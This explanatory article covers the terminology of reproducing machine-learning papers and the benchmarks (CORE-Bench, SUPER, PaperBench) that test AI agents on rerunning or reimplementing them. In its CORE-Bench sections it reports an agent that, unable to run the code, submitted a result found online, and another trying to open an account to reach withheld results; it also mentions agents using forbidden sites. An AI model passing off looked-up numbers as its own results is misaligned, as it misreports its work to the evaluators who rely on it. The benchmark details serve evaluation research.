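# Rerunning authors' code and reimplementing papers from scratch as tests of AI agents

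## What does it mean to reproduce a machine-learning paper?

Reproducing a published result means obtaining it again by repeating the work behind it. Scientists rely on this to find errors and to decide which findings they can build on. In machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, a typical experiment trains a model on examples and then measures how well it predicts new ones. Repeating such an experiment is often no easier than repeating one in biology or physics, even though all of it happens on a computer. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons: the training data may be unavailable, the description of the training procedure may be incomplete, and the code may be missing or wrong.

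Researchers now also test AI agents by giving them a machine-learning paper to reproduce and scoring the result. The task is quite different from one benchmark to another. In CORE-Bench the agent receives the authors' code, while in PaperBench it has to write its own.

### One paper, two assignments

In an invented example, researchers train a neural network to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones in photographs. They use 20,000 labelled photographs for training and 2,000 others for testing. Their paper reports that the network labelled 87.4% of the test photographs correctly, against 81.0% for an older method. With the paper, they publish a repository, an online folder that holds a script to train the network, a script to measure its accuracy, a settings file and a page of instructions. The photographs are also public.

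An agent can be asked to run the code in that repository. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line and a file editor. The model only produces text. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, turns that text into commands, runs them, returns the output, controls how much of the history stays in the model's input, and stops the run. The agent downloads the repository, reads the instructions and sets up the environment, which consists of the operating system, libraries, versions and hardware the program needs. Then it runs the scripts, finds the accuracy in the output and reports it. If the code depends on a library version that no longer installs, the agent has to find a workaround. It may do all of this without working out why the network classifies leaves well.

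The other assignment is to build the classifier from the text of the paper. The agent has to work out the network's design from the authors' description, write the training and testing code, and run the experiment. It also has to choose values for whatever the authors left out, such as how they cropped the photographs or when they stopped training. Such omissions are common. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, considers written language a poor substitute for code, and mentions a team that tried to rebuild the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found several details missing from the first of the published papers.

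Both assignments end in a number, which the testers compare with a reference result, either a value from the paper or one from a trusted run of the code. They cannot insist on an exact match, because the program draws the network's starting values at random and shuffles the training examples. A random seed is the number that starts the program's random-number generator, so two runs with the same seed draw the same sequence. Different seeds produce different networks, and occasionally the results differ enormously. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an experiment with LeNet5, a small, well-known network, in which 16 training runs with the same settings but different seeds ended at accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. Gundersen notes that hardware, operating system and compiler settings can also change the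 outcome, so fixing the seed does not remove all the variation. For the leaf paper, a careful tester might run the authors' code several times, see accuracies between 86.8% and 87.9%, and accept any answer close to that range.

### Opposite definitions

In everyday English, "reproduce" and "replicate" mean nearly the same thing, and either could describe rerunning the authors' code or reimplementing a paper from scratch. Researchers have tried for three decades to give the two words separate meanings, but different groups have settled on opposite definitions.

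Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, and Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, both start their histories of the terms with Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who processed recordings of seismic waves. From at least 1990, Claerbout required doctoral students to leave their theses in a state that let a colleague rebuild the figures with a single command. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Replicability vs. reproducibility*, quotes a 1992 paper in which Claerbout and Martin Karrenbach described a button in every figure caption that would recalculate the figure from its data, parameters and programs. Judging reproducibility in this sense no longer took an expert; "a clerk can do it", they wrote. People who follow Claerbout's usage use "replicate" for the harder job of writing new software from a published description and getting sufficiently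 similar results.

Donoho, Maleki and colleagues (2009), in *Reproducible Research in Computational Harmonic Analysis*, call computational research reproducible when its authors make all the details (code and data) conveniently available to others. Peng and colleagues, writing about epidemiology in 2006, used "replication" for a more demanding standard, in which independent investigators confirm a finding with their own data, methods, laboratories and instruments. Replication is expensive, and sometimes impossible when the data come from a single outbreak of disease, so Peng and colleagues proposed reproducibility, with shared data and software, as a minimum standard that researchers could meet.

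Drummond (2009), a machine-learning researcher, then swapped the two terms in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, using "replicability" for running the same experiment again and "reproducibility" for reaching the same result by different means. Barba believes this was the first work to swap them outright, and quotes Liberman's plea to reject the swap because it nearly reversed the terms' established meanings. Plesser sides with Drummond on the vocabulary. Analytical chemists also use "reproducibility" when conditions change. They speak of repeatability when one person takes several measurements in quick succession with the same equipment, and of reproducibility when different people measure in different laboratories.

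The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that publishes journals and conference papers, has swapped its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced". It adopted the original definitions in 2016 for the badges it attaches to articles after somebody has checked their results. Results were "replicated" if a different team obtained them with the authors' own artifacts, such as code and data, and "reproduced" if that team developed its artifacts completely independently. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the society's publications board made the swap on the advice of a standards body, to match usage outside computing. Badges already on articles did not change, so "Results Replicated" means that somebody used the authors' own material if the badge dates from 14 May 2020 or earlier, and that somebody built everything afresh if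 it is newer.

### What stays fixed and what changes

The disagreement is mostly about labels. Nearly every proposed scheme starts from the same components of an experiment, chiefly the code, the data and the team, and names the ways to keep some and change others. An AI agent always counts as a different team from the authors, so only the code and data can be either kept or changed.

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Running the leaf repository clearly fits this definition. Replicability means consistent results across studies that have each obtained their own data, which would clearly include a fresh study with photographs of new leaves. Neither term fits the work of an agent that writes new code and trains a model on the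 original 20,000 photographs, and the National Academies report has no other term for it.

Pineau and colleagues, who led or took part in the reproducibility programme of the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the main gatherings in machine learning, classify repetitions by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. Work is "reproducible" when both stay the same, "replicable" when only the data differ, "robust" when only the analysis differs, and "generalisable" when both differ. They give reimplementation of the code as an example of robustness. Strictly, moving to another computer might also count as a change of analysis, but they treat that as negligible.

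Gundersen classifies reproductions by what the original authors shared: text only (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3), or all three (R4). Running the leaf repository is R4. Building the classifier from the paper is R3 if the agent gets the photographs, and R1 if it has to find its own. Gundersen also defines three grades of closeness to the original. The closest requires identical outcomes, which for the leaf classifier means the same label on every photograph. In the middle grade, the labels may differ as long as the same analysis, here a comparison of accuracies, supports the same conclusion. In the loosest, the analysis may differ too, as long as the conclusion is the same. A rebuilt network with 84% accuracy could therefore count as a success, since it still beats the older method's 81.0%, but a tester who holds it to a reference result of 87.4% would mark it as a failure.

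Desai and colleagues draw the distinction closest to the one between rerunning code and reimplementing a paper. In their terms, "dependent" reproducibility uses the original code and data, while "independent" reproducibility means reimplementing the experiment from its published description. The match is imperfect because their independent kind does without the original data as well as the code, and they count a rerun as reproduction only if somebody also examines whether the code correctly carries out the experiment in the paper. They call a rerun without that step "external repeatability" and think it adds little to anyone's trust in the finding. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), a literature review, defines replicability more loosely, as covering a different team with different code "and/or" data, which includes reimplementation whether or not the original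 data are reused.

| Scheme | Authors' code and data | New code, authors' data |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout's usage, according to Plesser | reproducibility | replicability |
| Drummond | replicability | reproducibility, in a modest form |
| ACM, 2016 | replicated | reproduced, if the shared data are no obstacle |
| ACM, since 2020 | reproduced | replicated, with the same proviso |
| National Academies | reproducibility | no term |
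| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | robust |
| Gundersen | R4 | R3 |
| Desai and colleagues | dependent reproducibility, if somebody checks the code | independent reproducibility, roughly |
| *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* | reproducibility | replicability |

Some real cases don't fit neatly into either column. Plesser recounts one from a paper by Patil and colleagues, who had defined reproducibility as reuse of the original code. They then came across a study whose published code and data were incomplete or incorrect, but whose results another group had obtained by writing new code. Patil and colleagues said the group had "reproduced" the results, but admitted that their own definition ruled this out. An agent that rewrites half of a badly broken repository is in much the same position.

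### Is rerunning worth the trouble?

Drummond distinguished reproducibility from replicability to argue that rerunning an experiment is a poor substitute for repeating it independently. "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", and the changes make a repetition convincing. The main example is the speed of light. In 1676 Rømer reported that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations involving Jupiter's orbit and its moons. Bradley's work on the apparent movement of stars persuaded most of them more than fifty years later, and it had almost nothing in common with Rømer's observations except the conclusion. Watching Io again in the same way would not have persuaded the doubters, because their explanations predicted the same eclipses.

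In an online discussion of the paper, Drummond applied this to machine learning. Suppose an experiment supports the idea that unlabelled examples can improve a classifier. Rerunning the same software on the same data adds no support for the idea, but getting the same result with other algorithms and data sets does. An exact repetition can confirm that the authors did what they reported, but Drummond thought fraud was too rare to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers of collecting and checking everyone's code. Gundersen is nearly as dismissive of running the same program on the same hardware, where the second investigator merely pushes a button. Using a different computer with different supporting software at least introduces some variation.

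Rerunning a paper's code is still a worthwhile check because it often fails, even if success proves little. Soeren Sonnenburg, an advocate of open-source software in machine learning, replied in the same discussion that just replicating results had often been hard. In a study summarised by Desai and colleagues, Collberg and Proebsting later tried to execute the code behind 601 papers in computer systems research, without checking whether the results were right. They succeeded in 32.3% of cases when time was short and they could not consult the author, and in 54.0% when they had ample time and the author's help.

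The authors' code also makes a failed reimplementation informative. Suppose an agent rebuilds the leaf classifier and gets 79%. The authors may have let some test photographs slip into the training set, in which case rerunning their scripts would have returned 87.4% and hidden the mistake. The agent's own code may have a bug, or the paper may omit a setting that matters. The 79% alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Donoho and colleagues had argued, against people who wanted reproduction to mean rewriting the software from scratch, that when two results disagree, the only way to find out why is to compare the code and data in detail. Plesser accepts Drummond's vocabulary but disagrees with him here, and considers it essential to preserve the code. Others can build on the work if a rerun succeeds, and they have something to examine if it fails.

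Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. Pineau and colleagues point out that the success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to reply, so the gap probably overstates how much their help mattered. Still, it suggests that many failures came from details missing from the papers rather than from false findings.

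Drummond's case against treating a rerun as evidence for a scientific idea holds up well. The reply is right, more narrowly, that rerunning is an easy minimum check and that the material it requires has many other uses. Pineau and colleagues accept both arguments. They say that having the code does not guarantee that it is correct, and they see significant value in reimplementing an algorithm from its description, but they also say that verifying a result with the code is far easier than producing it from scratch.

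That difference in difficulty matters even more when testing an AI agent. The testers then usually assume the published result is sound and judge the agent by whether it obtains the same result, so they need to state what the agent was given. "Rerunning" and "reimplementation" make this clearer than "reproduce" and "replicate", each of which has been used for both tasks. In a rerunning task, the agent gets the authors' code and data, must run them, and reports the results. In a reimplementation task, it gets the paper but not the authors' code, and must write and run its own. The testers may or may not supply the data.

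## What must an agent do when it is given the authors' code?

An agent that receives the authors' code still has to get it running and find the requested result in the output. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests this work with 270 tasks based on 90 papers. The best agent in the paper solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks. Fifteen months later, Sayash Kapoor declared the hardest level solved, after correcting a number of mistakes in the scoring.

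### From 90 papers to 270 tasks

Testers need to know the right answer before they can mark an agent's, so somebody has to get the code running first, which can take a few hours per paper. To avoid most of this work, Siegel and colleagues took papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code in a form that already runs. Each entry, called a capsule, contains a paper's code, its data, and a description of the environment the code runs in.

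Siegel and colleagues started with 5,090 capsules on CodeOcean. They kept only those that belonged to a publicly available paper in computer science, social science or medicine, used Python or R, and included a README file with instructions. The code also had to finish within 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command, label its results clearly and give nearly the same results every time. One program they rejected gave a probability of 0.42 on its first run and 0.78 on its second. Of the 90 papers they chose, 37 came from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. They used 45 papers to develop their agents and the other 45 for the test.

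For each paper, they ran the code and wrote between one and eight questions about its output, 181 in all. A question might ask for a neural network's test accuracy after a certain amount of training, or for the correlation between two variables in a plot of kitchen air quality. The reference results come from these runs, not the paper, so an agent that correctly reports the program's output passes even if the paper gives a different number. Desai and colleagues would call this only "external repeatability", because the agent doesn't have to check the code against the paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes another benchmark, REPRO-Bench, in which the agent rates from 1 to 4 how well a social-science paper's main findings reproduce.

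Each paper yields three tasks, with the same questions but different amounts of help.

| Level | What the agent gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | the complete output of a successful run | find the answers in the output |
| Medium | the code and data, a Dockerfile and instructions for using it | run a Docker command, then find the answers |
| Hard | the code and data, with only the README for instructions | install the libraries, work out the right command, run it, then find the answers |

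At the hard level, the agent has to work without a Dockerfile, a list of instructions that a program called Docker uses to build a complete environment with the right versions of everything. According to *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for research agents that includes the hard tasks, the script that starts the experiment and the saved result files are missing too. This level most resembles downloading a stranger's repository from the web. At the easy level, the agent doesn't run the authors' code, so a failure there must come from reading the results.

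### One hard task, step by step

One of the papers comes with Python code that simulates how something, such as a disease, spreads through a network. Siegel and colleagues published parts of the log from a hard-level attempt at this paper by CORE-Agent, their own scaffold, running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent read the README, listed the files and opened the script it had to run, epidemic.py. It then tried to install the required libraries from requirements.txt, the file where Python programmers usually list them, but the repository didn't have one. The agent installed two libraries by name and ran the script, which stopped because a third, network_diffusion, was missing.

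The agent searched the web, found the public index of Python packages, and installed version 0.14.4 of the missing library. The script ran a little further, then stopped again because it needed a component called MultiSpreading, which was in version 0.6 of the library but not in version 0.14.4. The agent searched the installed files for that name and found nothing. It correctly suspected that it needed an older version, but it never found out which one.

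After sixty steps, the agent was searching for the paper's own page on CodeOcean. Its browsing tool couldn't run the JavaScript that the page needs, so the agent looked up how to create an account. It reached its cost limit without an answer. If it had got into the page, this would have been leakage, meaning access to code or results that the task is supposed to withhold. Siegel and colleagues have since blocked the site in their test software. They point out that a human could also find it hard to pick the right version without further documentation.

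With the right version installed, the agent would still have had to run the script and find the answers in its output. A script can also crash at this stage. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared how several newer agents handled a program that trains a classifier and reports its AUC, a measure of how well it separates two classes. The program loads its data with 16 parallel processes, which exchange data through a special file whose full path can be at most 108 bytes long. The folders in the test environment were nested so deeply that the path exceeded this limit, and the program crashed. Several agents found the cause and set the number of parallel processes to zero. The program then loaded the data in its main process and ran to the end, with the experiment unchanged.

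CORE-Agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed the same task in a more worrying way. The links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. Instead of repairing them, the agent searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted an AUC from a different experimental condition. It failed only because that was the wrong number. The grader might well have accepted the right one, even though the code had never run.

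Even after the code runs without errors, the agent has to choose the right result. In a social-science task with more than thirty output files, CORE-Agent needed a value from Figure A17 but took one from Figures 2 and 3. A medical task requires the AUC of one comparison out of four. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 calculated all four and then reported the wrong one.

### Scoring results that vary

CORE-Bench scores an agent by the share of tasks on which it answers every question correctly. Each task has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing.

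To allow for results that vary between runs, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside the 95% prediction interval, the range in which one further run should fall 95% of the time. Nadgir and colleagues print the code that calculates it, which amounts to

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their results, a measure of how far the results spread around their mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger when n is small, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the true spread. The 1 under the root accounts for the randomness of the new run, and the 1/n accounts for the uncertainty about the mean.

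Suppose three runs of a classifier give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.01. For three runs, t is about 4.30 and the root is √(4/3), or about 1.155. The margin is therefore 4.30 × 0.01 × 1.155, or about 0.05, so the grader accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87.

That range is wide for three runs whose results differed by only two percentage points. An agent could make a mistake that lowers accuracy by four points and still pass. Thirty runs with the same standard deviation would narrow the range to about 0.80 to 0.84, but running every paper thirty times would be expensive. In practice the width matters little, since only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary. A range that is too narrow turned out to be a more serious problem. If all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation s is zero and the interval shrinks to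 a single point, so the grader rejects even a difference in the last decimal place.

### What went wrong in 2024

Siegel and colleagues tested two scaffolds, each with GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini. One was AutoGPT, an existing general-purpose agent. The other was CORE-Agent, which they made from AutoGPT in only a few days by adding hints for each level and an automatic check that the agent had submitted its answers in the right format. The scores are for the 45 test papers.

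| Scaffold and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The best agent did almost as well at the medium level as at the easy one, so having to run a Docker command barely lowered its score. Its score fell 36 points from medium to hard, where it had to build the environment and find the command itself. In the logs, Siegel and colleagues saw agents try to install the same library repeatedly until they ran out of money. On the development papers, increasing the limit from $4 to $10 per task raised GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31%. Successful attempts cost 54 cents on average and failed ones $2.59, because an agent that was going to succeed usually did so quickly.

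The 40% failure rate at the easy level has a different cause, since the agent already had the complete output. CORE-Agent with GPT-4o correctly answered 88% of questions about text but only 59% of those about figures. It also did worse when answers were spread over many files. Papers that used R were harder than those that used Python, partly because R packages take longer to install and partly because many R programs produce a whole manuscript that the agent has to search.

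The agents were also inconsistent. Over three attempts at the hard level, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved 31% of the tasks at least once but only 9% every time.

### From 42% to 95%

Scores rose slowly at first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that tests many models with the same scaffolds, reports scores of 33% for GPT-4.1, 29% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 27% for GPT-5, all with CORE-Agent at the hard level. Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 51%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, seemed to do worse, scoring 42% with CORE-Agent and, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, 33% with a more general scaffold.

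Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. Kapoor's team checked the grading by hand and raised the score to 95%. Kapoor announced this on 3 December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. In the only two real failures that remained, the agent couldn't resolve problems with the packages or couldn't identify the relevant results.

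Claude Code did not help every model. These are the scores before any regrading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Kapoor did not know why the gap was so large for Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned the model to work well with Claude Code. The detailed hints in CORE-Agent, written for weaker models, may also have hindered it. Either way, the 42% was a poor estimate of what the model could do.

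The other 17 points came from the grading. In several tasks the three manual runs had agreed exactly, so the grader rejected answers over tiny differences in how computers round numbers. Other questions were vague and had more than one reasonable answer. Kapoor's team accepted the agent's answers in eight tasks and removed a ninth, which depended on a data set no longer online. Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents were scoring about 20%, because few agents got far enough to run into them.

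The 95% is hard to compare with older scores because, on the official *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, only the score for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has been corrected manually. The other entries still show the automatic grader's scores, and some of those agents presumably also lost points for correct answers.

### Passes that an agent had not earned

The corrections of December 2025 dealt mainly with correct answers that the grader had rejected. Nadgir and colleagues, a group that included most of CORE-Bench's original authors, also looked for answers it had wrongly accepted. They used a language model to flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, then read the flagged logs and all the failures themselves.

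Twenty of the 45 hard tasks had a shortcut, a way to get the answer without reproducing anything. One task required the label of the blue line in a plot. The plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order, so an agent could guess the label without drawing the plot. Another answer was the number of rows marked "TRUE" in a data file that came with the code.

They also found errors in 15 tasks, four of which had shortcuts as well, so 31 of the 45 tasks had an error, a shortcut or both. One reference result was the lowest value on an axis, though the question asked for the highest. In another task, the testers' three runs had agreed, but two more runs showed that the answer could change. A third answer depended on whether the agent used Python 3.12 with recent libraries or Python 3.6, as in the original runs. A prediction interval from three runs in one environment can't account for differences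 between environments.

Nadgir and colleagues revised CORE-Bench by removing 16 tasks, repairing 15 and adding 10. The new version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. Its grader tolerates floating-point differences, accepts an unrounded number where the reference result is rounded, and allows several answers to some ambiguous questions. An agent may still run only the part of the code it needs for the answer.

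Agents still scored high on the cleaned-up set. Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code solved 89.7% of the tasks, several versions of OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold with GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 reached 97.4%, and CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39. Kapoor's conclusion therefore holds, even though many of the original tasks were flawed. With so few tasks, small differences between agents mean little. The 95% confidence interval around a score of 97.4% runs from 86.8% to 99.5%.

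The choice of scaffold still has a large effect on accuracy. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting solved 94.9% of the tasks with Codex CLI but 51.3% with CORE-Agent, although Opus 4.6 solved 100% with CORE-Agent. Accuracy can also change a lot when a scaffold is updated. With GPT-5.1, it was about 40% higher under one version of Codex CLI than under a later one, which gave up much sooner. The time limits also differed, with five hours per task for CORE-Agent and 45 minutes for the other scaffolds. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 calculated the correct AUC in the task with the overlong path, but ran out of time before it submitted the answer.

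Dependencies were no longer the main obstacle. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures from runs that paired three models with different scaffolds. In the largest group, 18 failures, the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity. In 14 others it ran out of time trying one repair after another, and only six were plain dependency failures.

They also compared two ways of dealing with code that wouldn't run. Agents that found the cause and made a targeted repair succeeded 95% of the time, while those that abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own version succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was just as wide (96% against 68%) in the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because agents are more likely to start again when a repair is difficult. In one of the failed rewrites, Opus 4.5 couldn't install an R package and wrote its own version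 of the analysis, which ran but used different preprocessing and gave the wrong answer.

### Beyond the selected papers

All of CORE-Bench's original tasks come from CodeOcean, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* criticises the benchmark for this bias towards projects that already reproduce. Its 45-minute limit excludes most large experiments, and its questions cover only a few of each paper's results. Kapoor acknowledged that real papers might be harder to reproduce than the benchmark's tasks because of the time limit and the narrow questions.

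Nadgir and colleagues tested part of this worry with CORE-Bench OOD, a set of 19 tasks drawn mostly from engineering and physics, with a few from economics and computer science. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning that the tasks differ from those developers had tuned their agents for. Twelve versions of Codex CLI scored between 84% and 100%, so the new fields did little to lower their scores. The tasks had still gone through the same kind of checking as the others, and the testers had dropped the faulty ones.

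A small experiment in the same work was closer to ordinary conditions. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half of them prize-winning machine-learning papers and half from social science. They had not checked beforehand that every result could be reproduced, and this time they compared their results with the numbers in the papers. They made 25 attempts with Codex CLI and GPT-5.4 and 25 without any AI. They matched the paper in 18 attempts with the agent and 15 without it, and the attempts without it took about twice as long. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions.

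Eighteen out of 25 is well below the scores on CORE-Bench, but some of the repositories may not produce the published number at all, so the failures weren't necessarily the agent's fault. In one session, the agent estimated that training all 40 models for the paper would take more than ten days, a problem that CORE-Bench's time limit rules out. It stopped to ask what to do, and it and the researcher settled for models that the authors had already trained. The experiment also has obvious weaknesses, since the participants were testing their own hypothesis and they too had avoided papers that seemed likely to need more than 45 minutes of computing.

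### Repositories that need adapting

Bogin and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose repositories that few people use for *SUPER*. They drew them from a database that links papers to code, and kept to papers on text processing published since 2021. Half of the repositories in their main set had 14 or fewer stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like. Such repositories tend to have poor documentation and little maintenance. *AstaBench*, which includes SUPER, notes that one can sometimes plan a solution in broad outline, but that it is very difficult to predict which errors will come up.

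The agent usually has to change the authors' experiment as well as run it. In one example, it must train a model with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal values, and then test it on a new data set. If the repository already supports the data set, the agent may need to edit only one line. Otherwise, it has to write new code to load the data.

To limit computing, Bogin and colleagues asked for small models and very short runs, such as ones that use only the first ten examples of a data set. A task needs at most ten minutes of computing and no graphics processor. These limits don't necessarily make the agent's work easier, because it has to find where the program loads the data and how to limit it, and often has to make code written for a graphics processor run without one. The agent also can't copy the result from the paper, because nobody has published results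 for such a small version of the experiment.

Bogin and colleagues hired experienced programmers online to write solutions to 45 tasks. The solutions averaged 44 lines of code. When a task left a setting open, Bogin and colleagues added the programmer's choice to the instructions, so that every correct solution would give the same answer. The agent's numbers have to be within 0.01 of the programmer's. Unlike CORE-Bench, SUPER gives partial credit for a task with several values. A second score counts landmarks, which are pieces of output, such as a message that training has finished, that suggest the agent has completed a step. An agent can reach a landmark with the wrong settings, so this score measures progress more than correctness.

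GPT-4o did best with SWE-Agent, a scaffold originally designed to fix bugs. It got 16.3% of the values right and reached 36.8% of the landmarks. The 16.3% is close to its 21.5% on CORE-Bench's hard level in the same year, but the benchmarks use different scoring rules, so we can't tell from these two numbers which was harder.

Bogin and colleagues also cut the programmers' solutions into 152 smaller problems. For each one, they removed the steps that dealt with one difficulty, ran the steps that didn't depend on them, and asked the agent to do the missing work. They removed only the hired programmer's work, so the authors' repository stayed complete. GPT-4o with SWE-Agent scored 46.1% on these problems.

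The smaller problems show more clearly where agents got stuck. Agents scored 73% when they had to make code run without a graphics processor, 61% on bugs and other errors, and 54% on dependencies. These problems usually produce an error message to work from. Agents scored only 38% on changing an experiment's settings and 27% on preparing data, where a program may run without errors on the wrong input. They often hadn't read enough of the repository. Some tried to limit the data by passing a script a nonexistent option, "n_examples=10". Once they had chosen an approach, they stuck to it until it failed.

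## What must an agent do when it has only the paper?

An agent that has only the paper must write all the code the experiments need, run it, and check whether the results agree with the paper's claims. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set agents this task for 20 machine-learning papers. The best agent in its main test scored 21.0%. By August 2026 some models scored about 90%, but on a reduced version of the test in which nobody runs the agent's code.

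### What the agent gets and what it hands in

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI give the agent the paper, a page of instructions and an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify vague points in the text. The agent works on a Linux machine with one Nvidia A10, a mid-range graphics processor. It can look things up online, download libraries, data sets and published models, and use $1,000 of credit for experiments that need one of OpenAI's commercial models. The rules don't limit time or computing power, but Starace and colleagues stopped each agent after 12 hours in their main test.

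The agent may not look at the authors' repository or at anyone else's reimplementation of the paper. The testers list the forbidden websites for each paper and warn the agent that using them is cheating. A program then searches the agent's logs for the sites' addresses, and a person reads the passages it finds. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of 646 attempts had used a forbidden site, and gave those attempts a score of zero. This search can't detect code that a model remembers from its training data.

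The agent must submit its own repository, containing the code and a script called reproduce.sh that runs all the experiments. The testers copy the repository to a fresh machine with the same kind of graphics processor and run the script there. Only results from this run count, so an agent gets no credit for a table of numbers it saved while working, or for a result it obtained once with an earlier version of its code. The script must also include every installation step, because nothing the agent installed earlier exists on the new machine.

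In effect, the agent has to produce a repository that a stranger can rerun, which many authors don't manage to do. Starace and colleagues found that the published code for papers in their set was often incomplete or had bugs, and they don't expect that code to get full marks on their own test.

### Twenty papers with helpful authors

All 20 papers come from ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference, whose organisers chose them for a talk or a special mention. The topics range from language models to neural networks that solve equations from physics. Starace and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove unsuitable papers, then read some of the rest themselves. They excluded pure theory, new software libraries, experiments that need several machines at once, and studies that depend on closed models such as GPT-4 or on new data from human participants. Each paper also had to contain enough detail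 for someone to repeat the work. They contacted 42 authors to find 20 willing to help.

PaperBench is easier than an ordinary reimplementation because the agent gets an addendum with the authors' clarifications, although it can't ask them anything further. Raff also succeeded far more often when the authors helped. Gaps in the paper are therefore a less likely explanation for a low score than they would be for a paper picked at random.

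### One paper, step by step

One of the 20 papers is *What Will My Model Forget?*, by Jin and Ren (2024). Developers can correct a language model's mistakes by training it a little more on the questions it got wrong, but this can make the model fail on questions it used to answer correctly. Jin and Ren try to forecast which questions those will be. Starace and colleagues split the reimplementation of this paper into 921 requirements and quote three as examples.

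The agent begins by reading the paper and listing its experiments. Jin and Ren test their methods with different language models, data sets and ways of doing the extra training, and each combination needs its own run. The agent can't see the 921 requirements, so it has to judge from the paper which experiments matter most. The instructions exclude experiments that appear only in an appendix, but the agent still has to look there for details of the experiments in the main text, such as the exact wording of a prompt.

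The agent also needs a value for every setting, such as how long to train and how much to adjust the model after each mistake. Some values are in the paper, some may be in the addendum, and the agent has to choose the rest. Even a precise description can leave a case undefined. Another paper in the set is about programs that learn from numerical rewards, and one of its requirements is that the code sort the rewards into 32 levels. The code must rescale each reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. A reward of 0.5 becomes 16. A reward of exactly 1 becomes 32, but if the levels start at 0, the highest is 31, so the agent has to decide how to handle that reward. The choice may hardly affect the result, or the program may crash the first time it processes the largest reward.

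For Jin and Ren's paper, the agent then has to find the data and the language models. One of the three quoted requirements is to run BART0-Large, a language model, on the test questions of a collection called P3 and check whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. From the questions the model gets wrong, the agent makes two sets for the model to learn from, one to train the forecasting method and one to test it. The agent can easily get this wrong without seeing an error message. If its code marks an answer as wrong because of an extra space, both sets will contain questions that the model got right, and every later result will be slightly off. Agents in SUPER also did badly at preparing data, even though they had the authors' repository to work from.

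Next, the agent must write the forecasting method. One of Jin and Ren's methods compares the language model's internal representations of two questions, one that it is learning and one that it might forget. It also includes a frequency prior, a term for how often the model tends to forget the second question regardless of what it is learning. The agent has to build this method both with and without the prior, because the paper compares the two versions. It must also write the simpler methods used as baselines. A carelessly written baseline is as harmful as a mistake in the main method, because it makes the main method look better than it is.

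The agent has to follow the paper's method even if it thinks of a better one. *RECLAIM* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes reimplementation tasks, contrasts reproduction with the many tests of machine-learning engineering in which an agent may use whatever method scores highest. Those tests don't show whether an agent can carry out a method someone else prescribed and get the number they reported.

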